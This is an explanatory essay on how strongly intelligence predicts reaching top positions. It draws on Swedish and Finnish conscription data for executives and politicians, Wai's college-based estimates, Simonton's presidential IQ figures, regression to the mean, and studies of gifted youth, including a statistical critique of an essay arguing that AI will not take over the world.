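The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above 10 billion kronor, or $1.3 billion) was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5 per cent. Physicians scored higher on average, and engineers scored about the same. Chief executives stood out more for noncognitive ability. The median large-company executive outscored 92 per cent of men on that measure and was taller than 74 per cent of them.

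Few men do well on all three traits at once. Adams and colleagues combined the traits into one measure, weighting noncognitive ability at 58 per cent, cognitive ability at 31 per cent and height at 12 per cent. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 per cent on this measure. Because the weights come from a regression predicting which men become chief executives, these men would be expected to rank somewhat higher on the combined measure than on the separate traits, but other weights gave much the same result. The regression weights imply that an extra centimetre of height helped a man become a chief executive about as much as an extra IQ point.

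More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive, and almost none of them ran a large company. Some became doctors or academics and may never have wanted to run a company. But about 18,000 were in corporate management, more than 100 for every large-company chief executive in the data, and 3,610 of these managers ran smaller firms. Adams and colleagues doubt that so many managers would have turned down the top job, and suggest that experience, connections and luck determine who gets it.

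The three traits also explain little of what chief executives earn. Chief executives of large companies made about twelve times as much as men outside the occupations in the table, but a man with the same traits in an ordinary job could expect to earn only about 30 per cent more than average. On the logarithmic scale that Adams and colleagues use, the traits account for a tenth of these chief executives' pay premium, compared with 23 to 29 per cent for physicians, lawyers and engineers.

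Among chief executives, however, pay rises almost in a straight line with cognitive ability, with no sign of a plateau. Adams and colleagues used the individual test results to split the highest band into quarters, each containing about 1 per cent of the population, and pay kept rising along the same line. Each additional standard deviation of cognitive ability was associated with about 13 per cent more pay, or 7 per cent more among men running companies of the same size. But the three traits explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in pay, whereas company size explained almost 40 per cent.

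These results also come from Sweden, so they need to be reconciled with the plateau among Swedish earners. The mix of occupations at the top could explain both. Finance professionals earned almost twice as much as engineers but scored about six IQ points lower. A group of top earners that includes many finance professionals will have a modest average score, even if ability raises pay within each occupation. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, found no evidence that talent in finance had improved as its wages soared, either on average or at the top. It is unknown whether the mix of occupations differs enough between Sweden and its neighbours to explain the Finnish and Norwegian curves.

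### Founders, heirs and hired executives

Founders and heirs, who can run a company without competing for the job, scored lower than hired executives. In companies without family ties among the owners and directors, chief executives averaged 6.29 on the nine-point cognitive scale. Outsiders hired by family firms averaged 6.15, founders 5.77 and heirs 5.73. That puts founders and heirs four or five IQ points above the average man, and chief executives of nonfamily companies eight or nine points above him. In one passage, Adams and colleagues describe the difference between family and nonfamily executives as half a standard deviation, but in their own figures it is half a point, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

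Company size explains part of the difference. The average founder's firm had assets of 38 million kronor (about $5 million), compared with 600 million for the average nonfamily company. But the ranking was similar after Adams and colleagues adjusted for size. They suggest that families give up some ability by choosing from a handful of relatives, or that family executives make up for lower ability with connections and early experience of the business.

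Most of the men counted as founders here own small businesses, so their average is a poor guide to the founders of the largest companies. It does not show that people who build great companies are less able than people who manage them. The "founders" include anyone who runs a family firm and does not meet the definition of an heir. A firm counts as a family firm only if relatives are among its owners or directors, so an entrepreneur with no relatives in the business falls into the nonfamily group.

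The heirs' earnings and test scores partly support the idea that family background weakens the link between ability and success. They earned an average of 642,000 kronor, just above the level at which Keuschnigg and colleagues found that scores stop rising, but their test scores were not far above average. However, there were only 1,494 heirs. Even if all of them had been in the top tenth of earners, they would have made up little more than 1 per cent of that group, so inherited companies alone cannot explain why scores level off among high earners in Sweden.

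### American elites and their colleges

No register links the test scores of American executives to their careers, so the psychologist Jonathan Wai estimated their ability from where they studied (*Investigating America's elite*, 2013). He listed 29 colleges where the median student scored at least 1400 out of 1600 on the SAT, an admission test that correlates strongly with IQ. He estimated that a score of 1400 puts someone in the top 1 per cent of American 17-year-olds. He also included the twelve law schools and twelve business schools with the highest admission scores, graduate study at the leading universities, and a few foreign institutions such as Oxford and Cambridge. He counted anyone who had attended one of these as probably in the top 1 per cent in ability.

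On this measure, 38.6 per cent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, were in the top 1 per cent, as were 45.0 per cent of American billionaires. Among billionaires, the share in the top 1 per cent ranged from 69.4 per cent in investments and 63.3 per cent in technology to 25.0 per cent in fashion and retail and 22.6 per cent in food and drink. About one billionaire in eight had no college education or did not report any.

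Later studies applied the method to more people. One, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How smart are CEOs anyway?* (2015), found that 37.5 to 41.0 per cent of Fortune 500 chief executives had attended an elite school in each of four samples from 1996 to 2014. *Wealth Generation as a Form of Expertise* (Wai and Kanaya, 2019) extended the method to fifteen years of Forbes's lists of billionaires. The results are consistent, but a bias in the method would affect all of them in the same way.

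The method assigns everyone at a college the score of its typical student. When the 2013 study came out, Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, reported criticism that Wai had not looked at anyone's own grades. At Cornell, where the median was 1400, about half the students scored below the cut-off, yet all of them counted as above it. Wai acknowledges that elite colleges admit some athletes and children of former students with lower scores. He argues that they are roughly offset by very able people who chose less selective colleges, perhaps because they could not afford the others. That seems optimistic for this group, because future executives and billionaires are more likely than other students to come from wealthy families, and so to have benefited from such admissions preferences.

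An elite college's name and the people students meet there may also help its graduates get to the top. If so, they will be overrepresented among chief executives even compared with equally able people who studied elsewhere, and Wai's method will count this advantage as intelligence.

Another problem is that Wai used admission scores from the 2013 rankings. The chief executives were 57 on average in 2012, so most of those who went to college at the usual age did so in the 1970s. He defends this by pointing out that the same universities have led the rankings for a century, and that older and younger members of each elite were about equally likely to have attended one. But a university can keep its rank while its admission standard rises.

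The Swedish test scores suggest that the overstatement is large. Adams and colleagues found that 17 per cent of chief executives of large companies were in the top 4 per cent for cognitive ability. If those executives were spread evenly within that band, about 4 per cent of all the large-company chief executives were in the top 1 per cent, roughly a tenth of Wai's figure for the United States. Fortune 500 companies are larger than most of the Swedish ones and may recruit more intelligent people. But in Sweden, executives in the largest size category scored only 2.4 IQ points higher than those in the category below, although their companies had about seventeen times the assets. A difference of about that size would explain only a small part of the gap between the Swedish and American figures.

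## Are politicians more intelligent than the people they govern?

Economists have reasons to expect politicians to be less able than average. If a seat in parliament pays €60,000 a year, someone who could earn €30,000 elsewhere doubles their income by winning it, while someone who could earn €120,000 loses half of theirs. Caselli and Morelli argued in 2004 that less able people therefore have a comparative advantage in entering politics. Messner and Polborn added in the same year that everyone benefits from good government, whether or not they serve in it, so those who would lose most by taking office may hope that someone else will stand.

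Dal Bó and colleagues tested these arguments against the Swedish records and found the opposite. Swedish politicians are more able than the population, and the men in more powerful offices have higher scores.

### Swedish councillors, mayors and members of parliament

On the nine-point conscription scale, the average score was 5.1 for all men, 5.6 for men who stood for a municipal council and lost, 6.0 for councillors, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. The average mayor scored 0.68σ above the average man and the average member of parliament 0.84σ above, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. The average member of parliament therefore outscored about four men in five.

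These figures pool six elections from 1991 to 2010 but include only men born between 1951 and 1980. The oldest were 40 in 1991, so the early results leave out most senior politicians. Councillors outscored the local population in 96 per cent of municipalities, so a few large cities do not account for the pattern.

The table compares politicians with other professions only in 2011, when the averages for mayors and members of parliament were slightly lower. The leadership score is the army psychologist's grade for noncognitive ability.

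| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing council candidates | 5.5 | 5.5 | 286 |
| Councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
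| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Mayors had the same average scores as chief executives of medium-sized companies, though they earned about a third less. Doctors outscored members of parliament by one point on the cognitive test, or about half a standard deviation. Political scientists also outscored politicians, but scored no higher on leadership than part-time councillors.

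To allow for family background, Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their brothers. On the cognitive test, councillors scored about seven IQ points above the average man, and their lead over their own brothers was 70 per cent as large, or about five points. For leadership scores, the lead over brothers was 78 per cent as large as the lead over the population. The rest of the lead over the population reflects everything brothers share, which includes many of their genes as well as their parents' money and connections.

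Councillors' fathers also had ordinary incomes, ranking on average at the 51st percentile for men of their age, almost the same as fathers in general. Dal Bó and colleagues call Swedish politics an "inclusive meritocracy" for this reason, but the description suits the councils better than parliament. Fathers of members of parliament ranked at the 60th percentile, and 24 per cent of them belonged to the highest occupational class, compared with 10 per cent of all fathers.

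### Why able people stand for office

The economic argument is right that able people give up more income when they enter politics. Swedish politicians had above-average earnings before they took office, and pay seems to affect who stands. Leading local politicians were more able where the mayor's salary was high compared with local earnings. Politicians from occupations where pay rises steeply with age stood out less from their colleagues.

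Money cannot be the only motive for entering politics. Some local parties have almost no chance of filling a full-time post, yet their politicians still scored considerably higher than the average citizen of the municipality. Dal Bó and colleagues infer that many people stand because they care about policy or enjoy public service. Most councillors also keep their ordinary jobs, so they give up more free time than earnings. The theory that lost earnings deter able people fits full-time politics better, but Sweden's full-time politicians have the highest scores. Their posts are well paid, with a mayor's salary typically in the top 5 per cent of earnings.

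Parties then choose among the people who come forward. A Swedish party's seats go almost entirely to the names at the top of its list. Candidates in first place had the highest average scores, and scores mostly declined further down the list. The decline was steeper in municipalities where elections were close, which suggests that parties give ability more weight when they risk losing. Voters had little say in which individuals won a seat, so the Swedish scores mainly reflect the parties' preferences.

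### What Finnish voters choose

Finnish voters have much more control. Parties nominate the candidates and usually list them in alphabetical order, but every voter must pick one person, and those votes determine who receives the party's seats. The choice is demanding because the median municipality has 76 candidates.

Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, linked the Finnish army's cognitive tests and its 218-statement personality questionnaire for conscripts to municipal elections between 1996 and 2017. The first two columns in the table show how far candidates differed from the average man, in standard deviations. The last two show the effect, in percentage points, of one more standard deviation of a trait on a man's chance of standing and on a candidate's chance of winning. These effects come from comparing men who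 are equal on the other traits, and a dash means there was no clear effect.

| Trait | Losing candidates | Elected councillors | Effect on standing | Effect on winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | +0.21 | +0.35 | +0.10 | +1.3 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | +0.16 | +0.33 | +0.13 | +4.4 |
| Visual patterns | +0.09 | +0.12 | -0.09 | -2.4 |
| Leadership motivation | +0.34 | +0.44 | +0.48 | -2.2 |
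| Dutifulness | +0.25 | +0.41 | +0.25 | +2.8 |
| Energy | +0.14 | +0.34 | – | +4.5 |
| Achievement striving | +0.23 | +0.36 | -0.05 | – |
| Sociability | +0.22 | +0.31 | – | – |
| Self-confidence | +0.10 | +0.21 | -0.29 | -2.4 |
| Deliberation | +0.04 | +0.17 | -0.12 | – |
| Masculine interests | -0.17 | -0.02 | -0.16 | +1.9 |

The wish to lead was the best predictor of standing for office. It was associated with an increase of 0.48 percentage points in the chance of standing, which is substantial given that only about 1.8 per cent of eligible people stood in 2017. The increase was almost four times the effect of arithmetic reasoning. Arithmetic mattered more once men had become candidates. About a quarter of the candidates with test scores won a seat, and those who scored one standard deviation higher in arithmetic were 4.4 percentage points more likely to win.

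Jokela and colleagues also compared candidates of the same party in the same municipality and election who had similar education, jobs and incomes. Among these candidates, arithmetic was the strongest predictor of winning, at 3.0 percentage points, followed by dutifulness at 2.3 and energy at 2.0. Leadership motivation no longer had a clear effect. This comparison probably understates the role of ability, because ability helps people get the education and jobs that may attract votes.

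Finnish politicians' advantage over other men was smallest on the pattern test. This test resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, which psychologists often regard as one of the best single measures of *g*. Verbal and arithmetic tests depend more on schooling, so the politicians' advantage may lie partly in skills they learned at school. On the army's combined intelligence score, however, the gap between politicians and the population was very similar to Sweden's.

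Dutifulness measures honesty by asking conscripts about their own attitudes and behaviour, such as whether they would return excess change to a shop. The test also includes a scale that detects attempts to make a good impression. Future politicians differed from other men on this scale by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which suggests that they weren't simply better at presenting themselves well.

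Finnish members of parliament had a larger lead. They scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation above the population in verbal reasoning, two-thirds in arithmetic and a quarter on visual patterns. In verbal reasoning and arithmetic, they were roughly level with professionals such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, whereas local councillors were closer to technicians. Members of parliament stood out even more for their wish to lead, which was more than a standard deviation above average. The national sample is small, with fewer than a thousand male candidates from three elections.

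Jaakko Meriläinen, one of the study's economists, suggested in the Stockholm School of Economics' *Personality traits and cognitive ability in political selection* that voters may not be "as easily misled by flashy campaigns as some might think". The local results are weak evidence for this, because few of the local campaigns were flashy. The median candidate in 2017 spent less than €200, and about half of voters in a survey said they knew their candidate personally. Voters can judge the ability of a neighbour or colleague better than that of a candidate they know only from television.

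It is less clear that cleverer councillors govern better. Municipalities whose councillors scored higher in verbal and arithmetic reasoning had healthier finances, but this may be because prosperous places have more able candidates. Jokela and colleagues therefore examined close contests within parties, in which a few votes decided whether a high or a low scorer took the seat. The estimates for verbal and arithmetic ability were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. Electing more people with a strong wish to lead, however, improved municipal finances in most versions of this test.

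### Denmark and the United States

Dahlgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Inclusive Meritocracy*, had no test scores, so they measured Danish politicians' ability by education and by an earnings score, which compares a person's income with that of people of similar age and education who work in the same sector and municipality. Newly elected councillors averaged 0.31 standard deviations above the population on the earnings score, and new members of parliament averaged 1.04. The winners also generally outscored their siblings.

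This earnings score is a poor substitute for an intelligence test. In Sweden, a similar score correlates at only 0.17 with the cognitive score. Predicting the IQ of Swedish members of parliament from their earnings scores would give an average of about 103, when their actual average is about 113. The Danish results therefore show that politicians do well in the labour market, but provide little information about their intelligence.

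The evidence on American legislators is also indirect. Wai applied his college method to senators and representatives, where it has the same weaknesses as for chief executives. In *Fortunate Sons*, Feigenbaum, Hall and colleagues (2026) used census records to compare members of Congress born between 1830 and 1950 with their brothers. The brothers shared about half of the members' advantage in wealth, education and occupation. *The Persistence of Power* reports that children of wealthy and privileged families were substantially overrepresented among American politicians of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Family seems to have mattered more in the United States than it does in Sweden, though neither study measured ability.

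### Women and other political systems

Dal Bó and colleagues analysed test scores only for men, although women held 42 per cent of the seats in the Swedish parliament and a quarter of the mayoralties over the elections they studied. Female politicians in Sweden had earnings scores at least as far above average as those of their male colleagues. In Finland, they were better educated and earned more than other women. Jokela and colleagues add that women may need to be especially capable to overcome bias among parties and voters. Female politicians therefore probably also score above average on intelligence tests, but the size of the gap is unknown.

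Sweden and Finland are also rich, stable democracies with proportional representation, well-organised parties and good public schools. Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extending their results to the rest of the world. Wealth and connections could matter more, and ability less, where candidates must pay for their own campaigns or where people seek office to collect bribes.

### Presidents and monarchs

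Many of the IQ figures for American presidents that circulate widely online come from the psychologist Dean Simonton. The Wilson Quarterly's *Smart and Smarter* reports some of his estimates: 175 for John Quincy Adams, 160 for Thomas Jefferson, 159.8 for John F. Kennedy, 138.5 for George W. Bush and 130 for Ulysses S. Grant, the lowest of all. If these were ordinary IQ scores, even Grant would be in the top 2 or 3 per cent of the population.

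The presidents' IQ figures are estimates. As Simonton (2018) explains in *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, few if any presidents have a certified IQ test result, and most died before they could have taken a test. The estimates go back to the psychologist Catharine Cox's 1926 study of 301 eminent people. Her raters read accounts of each person's early development and judged how advanced it was for their age. Cox used the original definition of IQ, mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performs like a twelve-year-old has an IQ of 150. A figure of 175 on this scale means that Adams was extremely precocious, not that he was five standard deviations above the average adult.

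Only eight of Cox's subjects became president, the last of them Grant. To cover the others, Simonton used two further measures. One was a score for "intellectual brilliance", based on adjectives that raters chose after reading biographical extracts with the names removed. The other was openness to experience, a personality trait that presidents' biographers had rated by questionnaire. He used the relationships among the three measures to fill in the missing values. Most of the presidents' IQs are therefore statistical predictions based on other people's impressions of their character. The brilliance scores ended with Ronald Reagan, so George W. Bush's IQ must rest largely on ratings of his openness, which were low.

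The few actual test results give reason for caution. Kennedy scored 119 on the Otis intelligence test, according to *Bush IQ Myth* (2001), a web page from the Unit for the Study of Personality in Politics, an American academic research group. That is about 40 points below Simonton's estimate, though the group considers the Otis test less than ideal. Bush scored 1206 on the SAT, which UPI (2004) took as a sign that he was "reasonably but not exceptionally intelligent". A popular internet hoax had given him an IQ of 91.

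Simonton focuses on how well presidents performed. Intellectual brilliance correlated at 0.56 with experts' ratings of presidential greatness, while the IQ estimates correlated at only 0.31 to 0.34. But brilliance includes being artistic, curious, wise and idealistic, and "intelligent" is only one of its dozen adjectives. Removing names from the extracts also doesn't remove hindsight, because the biographers knew how each presidency had turned out. Simonton argues against such a halo effect, noting that experts' ratings of presidents' integrity are only weakly related to ratings of their greatness. That shows that experts can judge a president's achievements separately from his morals, but they may find it harder to judge them separately from his intellect.

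Simonton also studied 342 European monarchs. Raters had judged the monarchs' intelligence from biographies, knowing whom they were rating. Rated intelligence correlated at 0.67 with rated leadership but at only 0.13 with the number of notable events in a reign, which is a more objective measure. Since most monarchs inherit the throne, these correlations concern how they ruled and do not show whether intelligence helps people gain power.

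### People who took power by force

Dal Bó and colleagues consider it indisputable that who leads an autocracy affects its policy, since rulers there face few constraints. Yet very little is known about the intelligence of people who seized power. The Nordic results may not apply to them, because they did not have to satisfy a party committee or win over voters, and a talent for violence or conspiracy may have helped them more than skill at arithmetic.

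Simonton's methods would be even less reliable for dictators than for presidents. Cox's raters needed trustworthy records of childhood, and a dictator can have his own records embellished or destroyed. Biographers may also read cunning into the early life of anyone who later ruled a country. Even with accurate estimates for successful dictators, researchers would need to compare them with people who plotted coups and failed to learn whether intelligence helped. Few of those people have had biographies written about them.

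## Why are the people at the top seldom the most intelligent?

Chief executives of large companies, members of parliament and the best-paid men in the Nordic countries typically have IQs of about 115. Someone with an IQ of 145 may have a far better chance than most of reaching the top, but people with IQs that high are so rare that they will still be a small minority there. The typical IQ of people at the top therefore doesn't show whether intelligence above 115 brings more power.

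### From income to ability and back

If two quantities follow the bell curve together, a simple formula connects them:

expected ability = r × standing on the outcome

If ability and standing are both measured in standard deviations from the average, and r is their correlation, then expected ability = r × standing and expected standing = r × ability. Since r is below 1 for anything as complicated as a career, people who are extreme on one measure are on average less extreme on the other. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

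Adams and colleagues provide the figures for a worked example. The median chief executive of a large Swedish company is in the top 0.1 per cent for income and, as mentioned earlier, in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. On a bell curve, the top 0.1 per cent begins at +3.09σ and the top 17 per cent at +0.95σ, so

r = 0.95 / 3.09 ≈ 0.31

This is higher than Strenze's 0.23 for income in general, but within the 0.30 to 0.40 range that Kell and Lubinski (2014) give in *The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Maturity*.

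A man with an IQ of 145 is at +3σ in ability. His expected standing on income is 0.31 × 3 = +0.93σ, just inside the top fifth. Men of his ability vary around that point with a standard deviation of √(1 - 0.31²) = 0.95. To reach the top 0.1 per cent, at +3.09σ, he has to exceed his expected standing by (3.09 - 0.93) / 0.95 = 2.27 of these standard deviations, and about one man in 87 will do so. A man of average ability has to exceed his by 3.09 / 0.95 = 3.25, and only about one in 1,700 will. The man with an IQ of 145 is therefore about 20 times as likely to reach the top 0.1 per cent.

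The table gives the results of the same calculation for the whole population.

| IQ | Share of population | Chance of reaching the top 0.1% of income | Share of the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 50% | 1 in 3,600 | 14% |
| 100 to 115 | 34% | 1 in 1,000 | 35% |
| 115 to 130 | 14% | 1 in 380 | 36% |
| 130 to 145 | 2% | 1 in 160 | 14% |
| Above 145 | 0.1% | 1 in 70 | 2% |

The chance of reaching the top rises with each step up in IQ, yet almost half of the people there have IQs below 115. In a country with a million working men, 1,000 would be in the top 0.1 per cent for income, and about 20 of them would have IQs above 145. Another 1,330 men with IQs that high would earn less.

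Another Swedish figure is consistent with this calculation. With a correlation of 0.31 between ability and income, about 20 per cent of people whose income is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean should be in the top 4 per cent for ability. Among 148 male chief executives of large companies, the actual share was 17 per cent, well within the margin of error.

The calculation uses only people's ranks, so it doesn't matter that real incomes are far from a bell curve. But the result depends on whether the relationship stays linear all the way up. If the plateau that Keuschnigg and colleagues found among Swedish earners is real, the calculation overstates the most able people's chances of reaching the top, whereas the Finnish and Norwegian curves suggest that it may understate them. The value of r also comes only from chief executives, and other people with equally high incomes may be more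 or less intelligent than they are. Finally, able people tend to come from better-off families, so the ratio of 20 doesn't measure the causal effect of intelligence.

### Would leaders be geniuses if intelligence mattered?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used the Swedish scores in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that future AI systems may process information far better than people do, and they regard IQ as an approximate measure of that ability in humans. If the ability were key to leading companies or countries, they argue, "we would expect CEOs and leaders to come from the top 0.1%" of scores. Swedish politicians and chief executives score well below that level on average, so they conclude that the ability is not key to leadership.

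According to the formula, the typical person at the threshold of the top 0.1 per cent for income would be at the same threshold for ability only if r were exactly 1. Intelligence alone would have to determine income, with no room for luck, charm, health or family money. The next table shows the results for weaker correlations.

| Correlation between ability and income | Typical IQ at the threshold of the top 0.1% for income | Chance of reaching the top 0.1%, IQ 145 compared with IQ 100 | Share of the top 0.1% with an IQ above 145 |
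|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 111 | 9 times | 1% |
| 0.31 | 114 | 20 times | 2% |
| 0.40 | 119 | 50 times | 4% |
| 0.70 | 132 | 11,000 times | 19% |

If the correlation between intelligence and success were 0.70, intelligence would explain about half of the variation in success, more than almost any other factor explains in the social sciences. Someone with an IQ of 145 would be thousands of times as likely as the average person to reach the top, but four out of five people at the top would still have IQs below 145. A shortage of geniuses among leaders is therefore weak evidence that intelligence matters little.

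Barak and Edelman are right that factors other than test scores mostly decide who leads, because a correlation of 0.31 means that ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Their second argument, which the formula does not address, is that long-term decisions seem to reward intelligence less. They infer this from the fact that Swedish doctors score higher than chief executives and politicians, who have to plan further ahead.

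Another explanation is that these professions select people differently. Medical schools choose largely by school grades, which are closely related to test scores, while company boards and parties also look for experience and an ability to lead. A profession's average score mostly reflects who gets in, and is a poor guide to how much an extra point helps someone already in it. Among Swedish chief executives, pay kept rising with ability up to the highest scores.

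Perhaps boards undervalue intelligence and would do better with cleverer executives. Barak and Edelman call this implausible in a footnote, because companies pay chief executives so much that they should be getting what they need. Their reasoning depends on boards being able to recognise what makes a good chief executive, but they remark elsewhere in the essay that evaluations of chief executives tend to be controversial.

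### Why the tails come apart

The formula describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. The best-known explanation is in Lewis (2014), *Why the tails come apart*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong. The tails are the two ends of a bell curve, where the extreme cases are. Gregory Lewis observes that players in the NBA, the top American basketball league, average about 6 feet 7 inches, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. Similarly, the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the best of their time.

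Lewis imagines that wealth is the sum of a person's scores on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose that 10 people are at +4σ in intelligence and 500 are at +3σ. Both groups will be average in conscientiousness, so the more intelligent group will be richer, with an average wealth score of 4 rather than 3.

The richest individual, however, probably belongs to the larger group, because it has more chances to produce someone outstanding in both intelligence and conscientiousness. The most conscientious of 10 people will typically be at about +1.5σ, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of 500 will be at about +3σ, for a total of 6. This happens even though more intelligence always helps in the example and intelligence and wealth correlate at 0.71, more than twice as strongly as the Swedish figures imply.

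Lewis also explains this geometrically, representing ability and success as two arrows and their correlation as the cosine of the angle between them. (The essay calls this R-square, but the formula holds for r.) At a correlation of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees, and people at +4σ on the first measure average +2σ on the second. At 0.31, the angle is 72 degrees, fairly close to the 90 degrees that would mean no correlation.

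In the comments on *Why the tails come apart*, one reader compared the ten best basketball players among the 1,000 tallest young Americans with the ten best among the next 100,000 tallest. The first pool would be about four inches taller on average, but the reader estimated that the two teams would be about equally good. Another reader ran simulations and found that the same person ranks first on two measures more than half the time only when the correlation between them exceeds about 0.95. A mathematical result from 1960 shows that, for any correlation below 1, the chance that the same person ranks first on both shrinks towards zero as the population grows. In a country of many millions, the most intelligent person will therefore almost never be the most powerful.

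Selecting people on a combination of traits can also create a misleading correlation between those traits, an effect called Berkson's paradox. American colleges often admit students with similar total SAT scores. Within a single college, students who are better at mathematics therefore tend to be worse at the verbal part, although the two abilities go together in the population. Something similar could happen among executives. If a company promotes people for a combination of intelligence and social skills, those promoted mainly for intelligence will have weaker social skills. A colleague who knows only executives may conclude that very intelligent people are bad with others, even if that is untrue of people in general.

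Real careers depend on more than two traits. Kell and Lubinski point out that very few people are exceptional in several largely unrelated traits. If a job requires someone to be in the top tenth for each of three unrelated traits, one person in a thousand qualifies. If it requires the top 1 per cent for each, one in a million does. Chief executives of large Swedish companies are consistent with this, since they stand out most for their combination of traits.

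People also have to want the job. According to Science Norway, Samuli Knüpfer and the other economists who studied Swedish chief executives suspect that many of the most intelligent people decide the pressure and uncertainty are not worth the money. Lubinski (2016), reviewing a century of research on gifted people, stresses how much they differ in their interests and drive to achieve. Such choices could lower leaders' average intelligence score without making intelligence less useful to those who try to lead.

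### Can someone be too intelligent?

Lewis considers another explanation, that a trait helps up to a point and then does harm. A very tall basketball player may be less agile, for example, and people with extremely high IQs might be more prone to mental illness. He accepts that such trade-offs probably exist, but doubts they could explain a pattern that appears almost everywhere two things are correlated.

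In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked directly for a turning point for intelligence. They used four representative surveys from the United States and Britain that followed 48,558 people from 1957 onwards. Each survey measured ability in youth and then recorded education, work, health and social life. For each outcome, they tested whether a straight line or a curve fit the data better, since a threshold at an IQ of 120, for example, would appear as a line that rises and then flattens.

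In Brown and colleagues' study, most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or had practically no relationship with it. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained on average only 0.1 per cent more of the variation, and the few stronger curves mostly did not reappear in other surveys or later years. The researchers found no level beyond which higher scores stopped being useful, and no harm from high ability.

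This is strong evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 100 or 120. It is weaker evidence about exceptional ability, because a representative sample of that size contains only about 65 people with IQs above 145, too few to affect the shape of the curve much.

The result is also compatible with the plateau in average ability among the highest-paid Swedes. If the very highest wages depend mostly on luck, average ability will stop rising near the top of the pay scale, even though each extra IQ point still raises a man's expected pay.

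### Differences within the top 1 per cent

To study exceptional ability, researchers need a test hard enough to separate very able people from one another, which the Swedish conscription scale cannot do. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. The study gives the SAT, which is designed for 17-year-olds, to bright children of about 12. Children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age get very different scores on the SAT.

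Kell and Lubinski report on 2,329 participants in the top 1 per cent, more than 25 years after the participants took the test. They divided the group into quarters by score, with averages ranging from 858 out of 1600 in the lowest quarter to 1231 in the highest. They compared the quarters on five outcomes: a doctorate, a patent, a scientific publication, a literary publication and an income in the top 5 per cent. The odds of each outcome were between 2.3 and 5.0 times as high in the highest quarter as in the lowest.

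Lubinski and Benbow (2021) note that even the lowest quarter did much better than the general population. They add that similar differences remain when researchers compare people with the same level of education from universities of similar quality, so admission to a famous university cannot fully explain them. Intelligence evidently still matters far above the level of most chief executives. But four of the five outcomes concern scholarship or invention, and only income is a form of power.

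The participants entered through talent searches, probably often with the encouragement of ambitious parents, so they were not a random sample of clever children. Stanley also aimed to help them learn faster. Both facts may exaggerate their advantage over the general population. They affect comparisons within the group less, because the lowest-scoring quarter came through the same searches, though the highest scorers may still have had more help at home.

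### The top 1 in 10,000

The study's most able group consists of 320 people who, before they turned 13, scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal part, as only about one child in 10,000 does. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) found in *Top 1 in 10,000* that members of this group were pursuing doctorates in their early twenties at more than 50 times the usual rate. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, traced the group's careers to the age of about 38, partly by searching for members on Google.

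Two other groups are useful for comparison. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) studied 259 people whom Duke University's talent search had identified as equally gifted. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) surveyed 1,650 people aged about 50 who had been in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning as children.

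| Achievement | General population | Top 1% in mathematics, about 50 | Top 1 in 10,000, Stanley's study, 38 | Top 1 in 10,000, Duke, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 2% | 25% to 40%, by sex and year of test | 44% | 37% |
| Patent | 1% | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research university | far below 2% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |

The most gifted did extremely well in academia. One in 13 of Stanley's group already had a permanent post at a research university, including Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley. Others were surgeons, software engineers and lawyers at large firms. The Duke group did less well but still far better than the general population, so Stanley's participants were probably not just a lucky sample.

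Their record in business is good but less striking. Fourteen of the 320 had founded companies by age 38, and one of these founders had raised more than $65 million from investors. Two of the 320 were vice-presidents of Fortune 500 companies, and one ran a protein-engineering firm. Among the 225 who reported their income at about 33, the median was $80,000 and the highest was $1.4 million. If the correlation of 0.31 held for them, about seven of the 320 would eventually reach the top 0.1 per cent for income. Most executives rise to the top after 38, so the study ended too early to test this estimate.

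In the older and larger group, 2.3 per cent (about 38 people) were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 4.1 per cent (about 68) were professors at major research universities. The men's median income was about $140,000, more than three times that of American men of similar age.

Some very gifted children do become extremely rich. As adolescents, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the singer Lady Gaga enrolled in a Johns Hopkins programme for talented youth, according to the NZ Herald. The newspaper calls them exceptions among the very rich, and they probably are, but very gifted children are so rare that they would be exceptions even if their chances of becoming rich were many times better than anyone else's.

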